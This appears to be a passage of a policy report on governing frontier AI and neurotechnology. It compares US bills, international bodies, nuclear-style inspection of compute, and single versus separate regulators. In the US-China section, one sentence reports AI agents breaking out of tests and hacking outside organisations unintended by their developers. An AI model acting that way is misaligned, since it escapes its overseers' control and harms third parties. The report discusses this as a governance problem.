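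The bill creates the post of under secretary only in its list of definitions and gives it no staff or general budget, a weakness that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes. An earlier draft summarised by the Office of Rep. Obernolte would have formally established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that already tests models, but the FRONTIER Act does not. The under secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so if better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, the law would not cover it.

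The bigger weakness is that companies choose their own inspectors. Under European device law, implant makers already choose and pay the notified bodies that certify their products. The French company PIP had a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, while it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The inspectors announced their visits, and PIP hid the evidence before they arrived. French officials exposed the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

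There is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied nearly 500 of these plants. For about half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment alone.

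The FRONTIER Act includes some of these protections. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they must send each report to the under secretary and the company at the same time, so the company cannot ask for a softer version first. The under secretary can order a repeat assessment, and must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be too dangerous. But the company still hires its verifier, and the bill does not stop it from replacing a strict one with a lenient one. The bill forbids tying an auditor's fee to the result, but for verifiers it leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary. People harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct, which is very hard to prove.

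The government could assign the verifiers itself and pay them from a levy on developers, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The bill already lets the under secretary charge developers a registration fee, so this would be a modest change.

### The three bills side by side

| | FRONTIER Act | Sanders-Casar bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with verifiers only for the largest companies | Systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, and any superintelligence | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
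| What may the body forbid? | Development, release or internal use that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Development without a charter, release without approval, and all superintelligence | Release by a developer that refuses to take part in testing |
| Who leads it? | An under secretary of commerce, though only the secretary can suspend a model | The head of a new department, with expert advisers | The secretary of energy |
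| Who appoints the leader? | The secretary of commerce appoints the under secretary | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Who pays? | Companies hire verifiers and pay a registration fee | The sponsors' summary gives no source of money | The department, with no new money |

Funding may matter as much as legal powers. Company fees cover nearly half of the FDA's budget and pay for many of the scientists who review applications. None of the AI proposals has a comparable source of income, and a regulator without enough qualified staff would have to rely on what developers told it.

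Under secretaries in American departments normally need the Senate's approval, but the proposed under secretary would not. The secretary of commerce could choose anyone, without a public hearing on the candidate's expertise or links to industry.

### One release under each bill

Suppose one of the largest developers finishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In the company's tests, the model helps biology students plan work on a dangerous virus noticeably better than the internet does. The model's safeguards block nearly all such requests, and the company wants to release it in a month.

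Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could go ahead without permission once it had published its risk report, even if its verifier's next assessment was months away. If the verifier decided that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, before anyone had finished a technical assessment. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, though the secretary could renew it. A federal court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

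Whether the virus tests would justify an order depends on what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable chance of great harm, so a secretary could argue that the risk only has to exist now, even if no attack is close. The company would reply that "imminent" must mean more, and a judge would have to decide.

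If the secretary chose to do nothing, no other federal official, including the president, could suspend the model over an imminent catastrophic risk, because the bill makes the emergency order the only way to do so.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the company would have needed approval for its plans before training and would need approval again before release. The department could refuse without showing that a disaster was near. The virus results might be enough to keep the model off the market permanently, because the bill bans the capacity to help design biological weapons. Safeguards might not change that, since they block requests without removing the capacity.

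Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Energy Department officials could test an AI model and report any virus-related results, but a company that had cooperated could still release the model on schedule.

If the company in the example planned to publish the model's weights, a FRONTIER Act order issued the day after release would come too late, because people would already have copies. The secretary would have to act before release, but the company could wait until release day to publish its risk report. If the company kept the model for its own research, the Hawley-Blumenthal ban on release would not apply, but the FRONTIER Act would, because its emergency orders cover development and internal use. Whether the EU's AI Act covers models at that stage is disputed. If the company had trained an equally capable model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, only the Sanders-Casar bill would cover it.

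### What the new Congress changes

None of the three bills appears to have left committee, and all three expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the bills will have to start the process again. After the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, a new law will in practice need support from both parties, because the president can veto a bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

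That makes the Sanders-Casar bill unlikely to become law before the next presidential election. Sympathetic committee chairs could give it hearings, but Trump has resisted calls for stronger federal oversight. His June order left developers free to refuse early access to their models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would be easier to attach to a larger bill because it has a sponsor from each party and requires little money.

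The FRONTIER Act has the broadest support of the three, but it could lose Democratic votes over its treatment of state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the act is meant to replace. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, so Democrats there might have to vote against a system their own state is developing. Anthropic has also circulated a rival draft.

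Even if the FRONTIER Act became law in March 2027, it would take time to have much effect. The secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders immediately, but the under secretary would have until September to write the rules for licensing verifiers. The largest companies would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so their deadline could fall in autumn 2028 or later.

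## Should authority be international?

American officials have no authority to inspect a Chinese data centre, and a company refused permission for an implant trial in one country can apply in another. These are the clearest arguments for putting some authority above national governments. So far, international organisations have published advice on both technologies, but none can stop a company or a state from using either.

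### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has won the widest agreement on neurotechnology. In 2024 it appointed 24 experts, led by the French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the American law professor Nita Farahany, to draft a text. They drew on more than 8,000 contributions from governments, companies, academics and civil society, according to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*. The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025) reports that government delegates spent a week revising the draft in May 2025 and agreed on it unanimously. UNESCO's member states adopted it in Samarkand that November as the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology.

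According to a summary by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions, the Recommendation applies to neural data, and also to eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance when someone uses them to infer a mental state. Chile's courts have left unclear whether such data is covered there. Under the Recommendation, employers should use neurotechnology only after consulting workers, and only on those who have individually opted in and can opt out at any time. Schools should not use it to improve the performance of healthy children. Devices such as earbuds with neural sensors should be easy to switch off, and governments should deal with marketing aimed at people while they sleep. The Recommendation allows augmentation, but states should make sure that their rules on it do not worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity.

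Nobody can enforce UNESCO's Recommendation on neurotechnology. UNESCO's constitution obliges members to put a Recommendation before their national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done, but a government that does both without adopting any of the measures has broken no rule. Dafna Feinholz, a UNESCO official quoted in UN News' *Mind over machine*, wants neurotechnology to work like a restaurant, where a customer made ill by a spaghetti carbonara can complain to the owner without knowing how to cook. But restaurant owners take such complaints seriously partly because a health inspector can close the kitchen. California's new law on brain monitoring at work is much narrower than UNESCO's text, but it includes a penalty.

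The United States, home to the best-known implant companies, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

### The OECD's older standard

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) covers only neurotechnology for health. Its nine principles include putting safety assessment first, protecting brain data and giving oversight bodies the expertise to deal with new problems. Like UNESCO's text, the recommendation is not legally binding. According to the OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024), 39 countries had signed up by April 2024. China, which has already approved an implant for sale, is not an OECD member.

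It is hard to tell how far those 39 countries have followed the principles. The toolkit's clearest example of national action is a voluntary French charter from 2022, which companies, research bodies and patient groups helped to write. It had 34 signatories in March 2024. Other examples are weaker evidence, including Canadian, American and European medical device laws that are older than the Recommendation, and an Irish innovation prize that has no particular connection with the brain.

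An OECD committee was supposed to report on progress within five years, by December 2024. The OECD's web page on neurotechnology lists conferences, videos and related papers but no such report. Some European groups have built on the principles. The European Brain Council describes a charter adopted in April 2025 that covers medical and non-medical devices, and plans for a "Seal of Trust". A seal could influence buyers and investors, but companies could still sell products without one.

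### What the neurorights movement asks for

Some scientists and lawyers have wanted firmer rules for almost a decade. In 2017, 27 neuroscientists, ethicists and AI engineers published an essay in *Nature*. Its lead authors were Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, and Sara Goering, a bioethicist at the University of Washington. Columbia News' *Experts Call for Ethics Rules to Protect Privacy, Free Will* lists the group's proposals. They wanted an international convention to define prohibited uses of neurotechnology, separate commissions in different cultures to set norms for augmentation, and controls on military uses like those the Geneva Protocol places on chemical and biological weapons.

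The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it does not forbid countries to make or store them, and it created no inspectors. Chemical weapons did not get an international inspectorate until 1997, when a much stricter convention came into force. A protocol for brain devices modelled on the 1925 one would restrict what armies do in wartime but not what their laboratories develop.

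*It's Time for Neuro-Rights*, a later article by Yuste, Genser and Herrmann, proposes five new rights: to identity, to agency (the freedom to choose one's own actions), to mental privacy, to fair access to augmentation, and to protection from biased algorithms. It is also more specific about institutions, proposing that the UN secretary-general and the UN's human rights chief first convene an expert commission of human-rights lawyers and neuroscientists to agree on what these rights mean. Special advisers would look into alleged misuse and consult countries with large research programmes.

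For the longer term, the article proposes a new treaty or additions to existing ones. It also proposes a special rapporteur, an independent expert who would visit countries and publish findings on violations. It says the UN should "consider the creation of a specialized agency" to coordinate this work and help write the treaty, but it does not call for a regulator that would license implants, inspect companies or punish anyone. Committees that monitor UN human-rights treaties mostly work by reading governments' reports, questioning officials and publishing criticism.

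How much a new treaty would add depends on the right in question. The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste helped to set up, compared its five rights with existing human-rights treaties. Columbia News' *New Report Promotes Innovation and Protects Human Rights in Neurotechnology* reports that the treaties protected agency best and identity worst, partly because they do not define terms such as free will. This gives some support to those who would rather interpret the existing treaties more broadly, except on identity, where the treaties contain less to interpret.

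The UN Human Rights Council has invited its existing treaty committees and independent experts to consider neurotechnology. Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN special rapporteur on privacy, has called for a model law that each country can adapt and pass for itself, according to JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025). A model law avoids the need for a treaty but protects people only in countries that pass it. Jared Genser, the lawyer among the three authors, has called the campaign for a treaty "an uphill struggle", according to the Tällberg Foundation's *Understanding—and Protecting—Neurorights*.

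### The Neural Charter

The *Neural Charter* (2025) comes closest to describing a global body for brain-computer interfaces. It is one of fifty ideas in a yearly collection of possible futures from the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body. Under the charter, a global governing body would work through regional committees, national regulators and a technical advisory board of experts in neuroscience, ethics and cybersecurity. Signatories would publish their research openly, certify hardware, and share the devices' algorithms only with one another.

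The proposal is only a few pages long and does not explain who would appoint the governing body, who would pay for it, or what would happen to a country that broke the rules. It also calls for registering people who have BCIs. A register would help to trace everyone with a faulty device, but if many governments could see it, they would also know who had a brain implant. That is hard to reconcile with the mental privacy that the neurorights movement wants to protect.

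### A scientific panel for AI

According to the United Nations, the Global Digital Compact, which its members adopted in 2024, included a commitment to create an international scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Radu (2025), in *Cognitive Frontiers*, points out that the compact overlooked neural data.

The panel has 40 members, who do not represent their governments. The secretary-general chose the candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members come from 37 countries, and no country has more than two.

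Seats are distributed among countries very differently from AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) puts 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess such models.

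The panel's job is to describe the evidence in terms that are "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In an early report, it warns that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that by the time policymakers have good evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act on it. But the panel cannot demand data from a company or test a model that the company wants to keep private. Its first full report is due in 2027.

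*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) covers much of the same science. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers. Readers can check one report against the other, though Bengio has a leading role in both.

### How the nuclear agency works

People who want an international body with real power over AI usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, able to inspect systems and restrict their use. A month later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he liked the idea. A UN advisory body considered it in 2024 and did not recommend an agency yet, but thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

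The IAEA opened in 1957. Its founding treaty, the Statute, gives it the jobs of spreading the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. All its member states meet once a year, and a board of 35 governments takes most of the important decisions between meetings. The outgoing board gives 13 of the seats to the countries it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 by region. The board members are diplomats, and the technical experts are on the agency's staff.

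The International Atomic Energy Agency's power to inspect comes mostly from a separate agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament.

A country under full inspection declares all its nuclear material, including its form and location. Inspectors weigh containers, take samples, fit seals that show tampering, and leave cameras running between visits. They then compare their measurements with the country's accounts. They may also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few specks of dust can reveal undeclared uranium enrichment in a building. For planning purposes, the agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough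 for a bomb.

If IAEA inspectors find that a country has broken its agreement, the director general tells the board. The board calls on the country to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the IAEA, can impose sanctions or authorise force.

In North Korea, this process found evidence of undeclared plutonium but did not prevent the country from building a bomb. In 1992 the agency's analysis of samples showed that North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. The board reported this to the Security Council the following year, and the Council asked North Korea to cooperate. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The governments that received the inspectors' findings could not agree on action strong enough to stop the programme.

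### What could an inspector count?

Inspection works for uranium because bombs need a rare material that is difficult to make and easy to measure. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but in practice manages perhaps 40% of that. To reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the FRONTIER Act starts to apply, a developer would need about 29,000 of these chips running for 100 days. Including cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 40 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use. A developer would need fewer of the newer chips, but the project would still need a large building and a big electricity supply, which satellites and grid records can reveal.

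One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. With so few suppliers, an agency could in principle record each chip at the factory and track it to its data centre.

Counting chips does not show what they are used for, however. The same data centre may train a dangerous model one month and run a shopping website the next. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. Inspectors would also track the chips, so that a developer could not train a second model in secret. The method should in theory let a country show that it had kept to a limit without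 handing over its models, but no rival states have used it with each other.

Even perfect monitoring of training would miss some important things. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 are as dangerous now as they were in 1960, but any fixed limit on training operations, including the FRONTIER Act's, would get weaker as training methods improve. A finished model is also easy to move. One with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, so it fits on a portable drive, and no detector at a border could find it. An AI inspectorate would therefore be much better at detecting the training of a new frontier model than at finding a stolen one.

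Implants are far easier to count, because every one has a hospital record. But an inspector who knew the total still wouldn't know anything about the latest software update or where the recordings go. Headsets would be practically impossible to track, since anyone can buy one online.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a better model for regulating AI than for regulating implants, because it exists to deal with dangers that cross borders. Bombs and badly controlled AI models are such dangers, but a faulty implant mostly hurts its owner, whose national regulator is usually best placed to help. National regulators can also cooperate without a new agency, as the FDA and its Chinese, European and Japanese counterparts already do on common standards through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum.

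There are still good reasons for international rules on neurotechnology. Brain recordings cross borders, as Girardi's did when Emotiv stored them in its cloud. Andrew argues in *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* (2025) that countries need to cooperate to stop firms from exploiting differences between national laws. Common standards could do a lot to address both problems, and inspectors would add little.

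Military use is the best case for treating implants like weapons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Neurotechnology* (2025) raises the possibility of an arms race in augmented soldiers, whose senses, reactions or endurance depend on computers. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that military neurotechnology has received less attention than civilian work despite its risks to international peace. But states would be least willing to let inspectors examine military devices or the people using them.

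### Rival states and empty seats

The nuclear comparison is weakest on who gets inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and does not require them to open all their nuclear sites. Inspectors work mainly in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect countries that have no frontier models and exempt the United States and China, which have nearly all of them. To be useful, it would have to inspect those two countries, which the nuclear system has never fully done.

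An international regulator of brain implants and AI could not rely on the IAEA's method of enforcement, which is to refer violations to the UN Security Council. The United States and China are both permanent members, so each could veto any action against itself.

Inspection could also expose secrets. An inspector who can check how a company trained a model may learn enough to help a competitor, and governments would worry about spies among the staff. American officials would probably not let Chinese citizens examine OpenAI's training records, and Chinese officials would be at least as unlikely to let Americans examine a Chinese company's. Nuclear inspectors face the same suspicion, but the basic design of a bomb is decades old, while the secrets of frontier AI are valuable because they are new.

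Treaties also tend to be slow, and the most important countries often don't sign. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding treaty on the subject. Negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving out the hardest cases. The convention exempts national security and lets each country decide how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all frontier models.

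Countries without much AI or neurotechnology have their own reason to be wary of an international regulator, because they would depend on experts from the countries they were supposed to oversee. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that almost all capacity for neurotechnology research is in the global North, though China's progress with NEO makes that less true than it was. *Ethics and Governance of Neurotechnology in Africa* describes a shortage of policies for the technology. But these countries have little chance of influencing AI and neurotechnology alone, so they may gain more from an international body than anyone else. At the launch of the panel's report, Guterres told governments "do not wait", because the longer AI develops without shared rules, the less say they will have (UN News, 2026).

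### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China hold about 90% of the leading computing power, so an agreement between them could achieve more than a treaty among all the other countries. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

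Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their published accounts of the meeting.

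None of these contacts has produced a limit on what either country may build or a way for either to check on the other. Trump told foreign leaders the same month that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg, so an inspectorate is unlikely while he is president.

The incident channel is more modest and could be useful sooner. AI agents have already broken out of tests and hacked outside organisations without their developers intending it. If an American model did this to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an attack. American officials could call to tell them that it was an accident and which servers to block. Both governments would have a reason to use the channel even if they agreed on nothing else, but each would have to take the other's word for what had happened.

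## Should one body cover both technologies?

Suppose a hospital in the European Union offers its surgeons a brain implant that helps them concentrate during long operations. Electrodes in the cortex pick up a pattern of activity that appears when attention drifts, and the surgeon hears a soft tone. To decode the activity, the manufacturer rents a general-purpose AI model, the kind that also drafts emails and writes software. The model's developer replaces it with a new version every month. The hospital pays for everything and tells its surgeons that the implant is voluntary.

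Nobody sells a brain implant that uses advanced AI, but it is a good test case because it would be both a surgical device and an AI product. Separate regulators could each handle their own part, as they do now. A council could require them to work together while leaving them their powers, or one body could take over regulating both technologies.

Two groups of European experts published advice on similar problems in autumn 2026. One stressed that brain devices and AI now form a single system, and the other emphasized that existing regulators need to coordinate. Neither group seems to want one regulator for both technologies.

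### The argument that it is all one system

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent panel that advises the European Commission, issued its statement on 8 September 2026. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group argues that officials should look beyond individual devices to "neuro-AI infrastructures", meaning everything involved in collecting brain data and turning it into AI products, including devices, models, cloud services, business practices and institutions.

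The device the hospital in the example is buying depends on the maker's servers, the rented model, the contracts that allow reuse of recordings, and the other surgeons whose signals helped train the decoder. Data protection law mostly gives each person rights over their own data. A surgeon could have her recordings deleted, as Girardi did in Chile, but the model would keep what it had learned from them.

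The group also worries about feedback in neuro-AI systems, which may infer mental states, adapt to the user and gradually shape how that person thinks. A surgeon who hears a tone whenever her mind wanders may learn to think in whatever way keeps the tone from sounding, even if a wandering mind sometimes notices a problem elsewhere in the operation. Data protection law barely covers this, because nobody has misused any data. The group accepts that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed, and it wants rules proportionate to both present and plausible future abilities.

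ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's five recommendations:

- Define and strengthen the protection of neural data, and of what others infer from it, under EU data protection law.
- Develop neuro-AI responsibly, including brain foundation models, which are large AI models trained on many people's brain recordings and then adapted to different tasks.
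- Protect people from disproportionate control when others use their neural data in decisions with serious consequences.
- Build European "public-interest governance capacity" for neuro-AI infrastructures.
- Carry out a "fitness check" of the EU laws that apply to neuro-AI.

None of the five names a new regulator. "Governance capacity" could mean a new agency, or more experts and computers for existing ones. A fitness check is the Commission's term for a review of whether a set of existing laws still works, so calling for one suggests that the group has not already decided to replace the regulators. The group seems to want a wider view and stronger institutions, and to leave open who should run them.

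Two months later it took a similar position on AI alone, in a joint statement with the EU's chief scientific advisers. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups ask the EU to enforce its existing laws and build up its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. They would let low-risk uses move faster and require stronger testing where a use is hard to reverse. An implant that only a neurosurgeon can remove would be hard to reverse.

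The infrastructure argument is convincing about what regulators should examine, but it does not show that one regulator has to examine all of it. Cars, roads, fuel and drivers also form one system, and most countries regulate them through several agencies.

### The argument for coordination

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, studied brain-computer interfaces that people might use for augmentation. The researchers reviewed the literature on ethics, governance and technology and interviewed technical and legal experts for RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). They held one workshop to test a way of distinguishing augmentation from treatment, rehabilitation and "optimisation", and another to check it with policy experts.

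Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026), a commentary on the report, adds that there were nine interviews with researchers and company staff in five countries. It also describes seven hypothetical scenarios, including one with a neurosurgeon recovering from a stroke and one with a class of students wearing headbands that record brain activity.

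The researchers found that no BCI on sale has yet shown robust augmentation in real conditions, and concluded that no existing set of rules could deal with such devices by itself. According to RAND's summary, good governance would require coordination between health regulators, data protection and consumer authorities, the bodies that enforce employment and equality law, defence oversight and standards bodies. Three problems fit none of these well: coercion in competitive settings, neural data, and responsibility for a device over its whole life.

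The report's nine recommendations are to:

1. regulate by use case, not just by technology;
2. protect the right to refuse;
3. address equity early;
4. protect neural data;
5. promote reversibility;
6. require accountability over a device's whole life;
7. coordinate regulators nationally and internationally;
8. monitor how the technology develops;
9. consider social acceptability.

Only the seventh is about institutions, and it asks existing regulators to cooperate.

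Regulating by use case is the most contested of the nine. The European Institute of Bioethics' *Brain Computer Interfaces (BCIs) Recommendations to the European Commission* recommends that legislators separate therapy from enhancement in law and add specific provisions on BCIs to the EU's planned Biotech Act. This separation could produce odd results for the neurosurgeon with the stroke. Suppose her attention implant brings her back to 95% of her old score on a concentration test, and a software update then takes her to 110%. The update would move her device into a different legal category, even though she has had no new operation and does the same job.

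RAND's researchers think the label matters less than how and where people use the device. According to Nexithon Technologies, officials would ask which ability the device affects, who benefits, who carries the risk, and whether people can really refuse. The update doesn't change the answers to those questions. Still, a regulator can't completely ignore whether a device restores a lost ability, because a surgical risk that is acceptable for someone who has lost an ability may not be acceptable for someone who hasn't.

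The report's evidence is fairly thin, consisting of nine interviews and some imagined cases. These can show that experts expect gaps, but not how often the gaps would hurt anyone or whether coordination would close them. Even if no existing regime is sufficient, a new one designed for the purpose might be.

### The three gaps in the operating theatre

**Coercion.** Suppose two surgeons apply to lead the department. One has a year of excellent attention scores from the implant, and the other declined it and has none. Nobody ordered either surgeon to have the implant, so a labour inspector would have little to investigate. The surgeon without it could try to sue for discrimination, but Nexithon Technologies points out that equality law does not yet distinguish between augmented and other people. A law like California's ban on collecting workers' neural data might not help either, because a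 hospital would claim that the safety exception covers monitoring a surgeon's attention.

*Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes amending the EU's main data protection law to settle the status of brain data. The surgeon's recordings would be safest if the law treated them as health data, but she isn't ill, and the hospital sees a score for her performance at work.

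The security rules are uncertain too. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices, so it would cover the surgeon's implant only if officials decided that the implant was not a medical device. Colarocco objects that the act would apply the same framework to a brain implant as to a connected thermostat, but this would be true only in that case.

**Responsibility over the device's life.** *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology* (Curtis) cites cases, reported in *Nature* in 2022, of patients left without help when companies closed or stopped supporting their implants. The American company Second Sight stopped making its artificial retina in 2019 and nearly went out of business the next year. About 350 people worldwide had the device in their eyes.

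The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with neural prostheses. For the surgeon, that continuity would depend on two companies. If she keeps the implant for ten years, she will have used about 120 versions of the decoder, and the model's developer could end the service at any time to put its computers to better use.

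A regulator would also need to follow her health for all that time. The review *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* proposes taking a small set of standard measurements from before the operation until the person stops using the device, adding measurements for each type of implant, and investigating whenever something new appears. This approach still needs trials at several hospitals before it can inform official guidance. It would also require neurosurgeons and nurses, and few AI regulators employ either.

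### Who would decide what

The table covers each decision about the surgeon's implant. The first column of answers describes roughly how European law would handle it today. The other two are possible designs that neither expert group has drawn up in this detail.

| Decision | Separate regulators | Coordinating council | Single body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does medical device law apply to an implant for healthy people? | Each regulator takes its own view, and a court may have to decide | The council agrees on an answer and names a lead regulator | The question matters less, because the body covers the implant either way |
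| May surgeons have the operation? | National authorities for the trial, and a notified body for sale | The same, with advice from the other members | The body's medical staff |
| Does the AI model detect attention well enough? | The notified body checks the implant, and the Commission's AI Office oversees the general model | Both, in a joint review | One team of medical and AI staff |
| May the maker install this month's version? | The notified body, if the maker reports that the change could affect safety or performance | The lead regulator, within limits the members agreed in advance | The body, within limits it set in advance |
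| Who may see the recordings and scores? | The data protection authority, usually after a complaint | The data protection authority, before the implant goes on sale | The body, as a condition of the licence |
| May the hospital favour surgeons who have the implant? | A labour inspector or court, under laws written for other problems | The same, with shared guidance | The body could forbid it in the licence, but courts would still hear disputes |
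| Who pays for care or removal if the maker fails? | No regulator clearly decides | The council can recommend a rule, but legislators must pass it | The body could demand money in advance, if the law let it |

A single body has the clearest answers in the table, partly because those answers depend on legislators giving it new powers. Legislators could give many of the same powers to existing agencies. For example, a device authority could require an implant maker to set aside money for removals without regulating chatbots.

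### What separation costs

Monthly updates make slow regulators a problem. Suppose the notified body, the AI Office and the data protection authority each had to check every version, and each took 30 days. If they worked one after another, the surgeon would get each version 90 days late, when three newer ones had already come out. If they worked at the same time, she would be only one version behind. A council that could make its members work in parallel would therefore be about as fast as a single body.

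Regulators can also approve some changes in advance. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future software changes along with the device, and the EU's AI Act has a similar rule. But such a plan works only if the device maker knows what will change. Here the AI developer decides what to change, mostly with its other customers in mind, and a version that is better at writing software might be worse at noticing that a surgeon is tired.

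The maker could hold back each version until it passed a test on stored recordings. Suppose the old version catches 900 of 1,000 recorded lapses, and the new one catches 930 but sounds twice as many false alarms. AI specialists can measure that difference, but surgeons have to judge whether the extra alarms would be dangerous during an operation. So people from both fields would have to review the same update under any arrangement.

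An update could also cause harm while working as intended. Suppose the June version can estimate the surgeon's mood from the same signals, and the maker adds a mood score to the hospital's dashboard. The notified body might find no new physical danger. The AI Office watches for large-scale risks from the general model and would have no reason to look at one hospital. The EU bans AI that reads emotions at work but makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the hospital would claim. The data protection authority might not find out until a surgeon complained. Every regulator could do its job properly, and the hospital could still monitor the surgeon's mood.

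The 2008 financial crisis exposed a real and much larger gap of this kind. State regulators supervised AIG's American insurance companies, while a small federal agency created for savings banks was responsible for the group as a whole. One AIG unit promised to cover losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. Neither set of regulators stopped it, and the US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue the group.

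### What merging costs

Britain went into the same crisis with one financial regulator for banks, insurers and markets, and it did badly too. The Financial Services Authority failed to deal with the weaknesses of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that suffered a run in 2007. In a 2009 review, the authority's own chairman, Adair Turner, concluded that it had shifted its focus towards how firms treated their customers and away from whether banks were sound. The government split it into two regulators in 2013.

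A joint regulator of implants and AI could easily come to focus too much on AI. More than a billion people use AI, while roughly 200,000 have brain implants of any kind, nearly all of them stimulators that treat illness. Ministers and journalists would mostly ask the regulator's leaders about AI, so the leaders could take a long time to address a problem such as infections around electrodes.

A single body could also have too little expertise in each field. In 2007 the British government planned to merge the authority that licenses fertility clinics and embryo research with the one that oversees the use of human tissue. Those two fields are far closer than neurosurgery and machine learning, but scientists and doctors told a parliamentary committee that a combined board would not know enough about either. The committee advised against the merger and the government dropped it, so their prediction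 was never tested.

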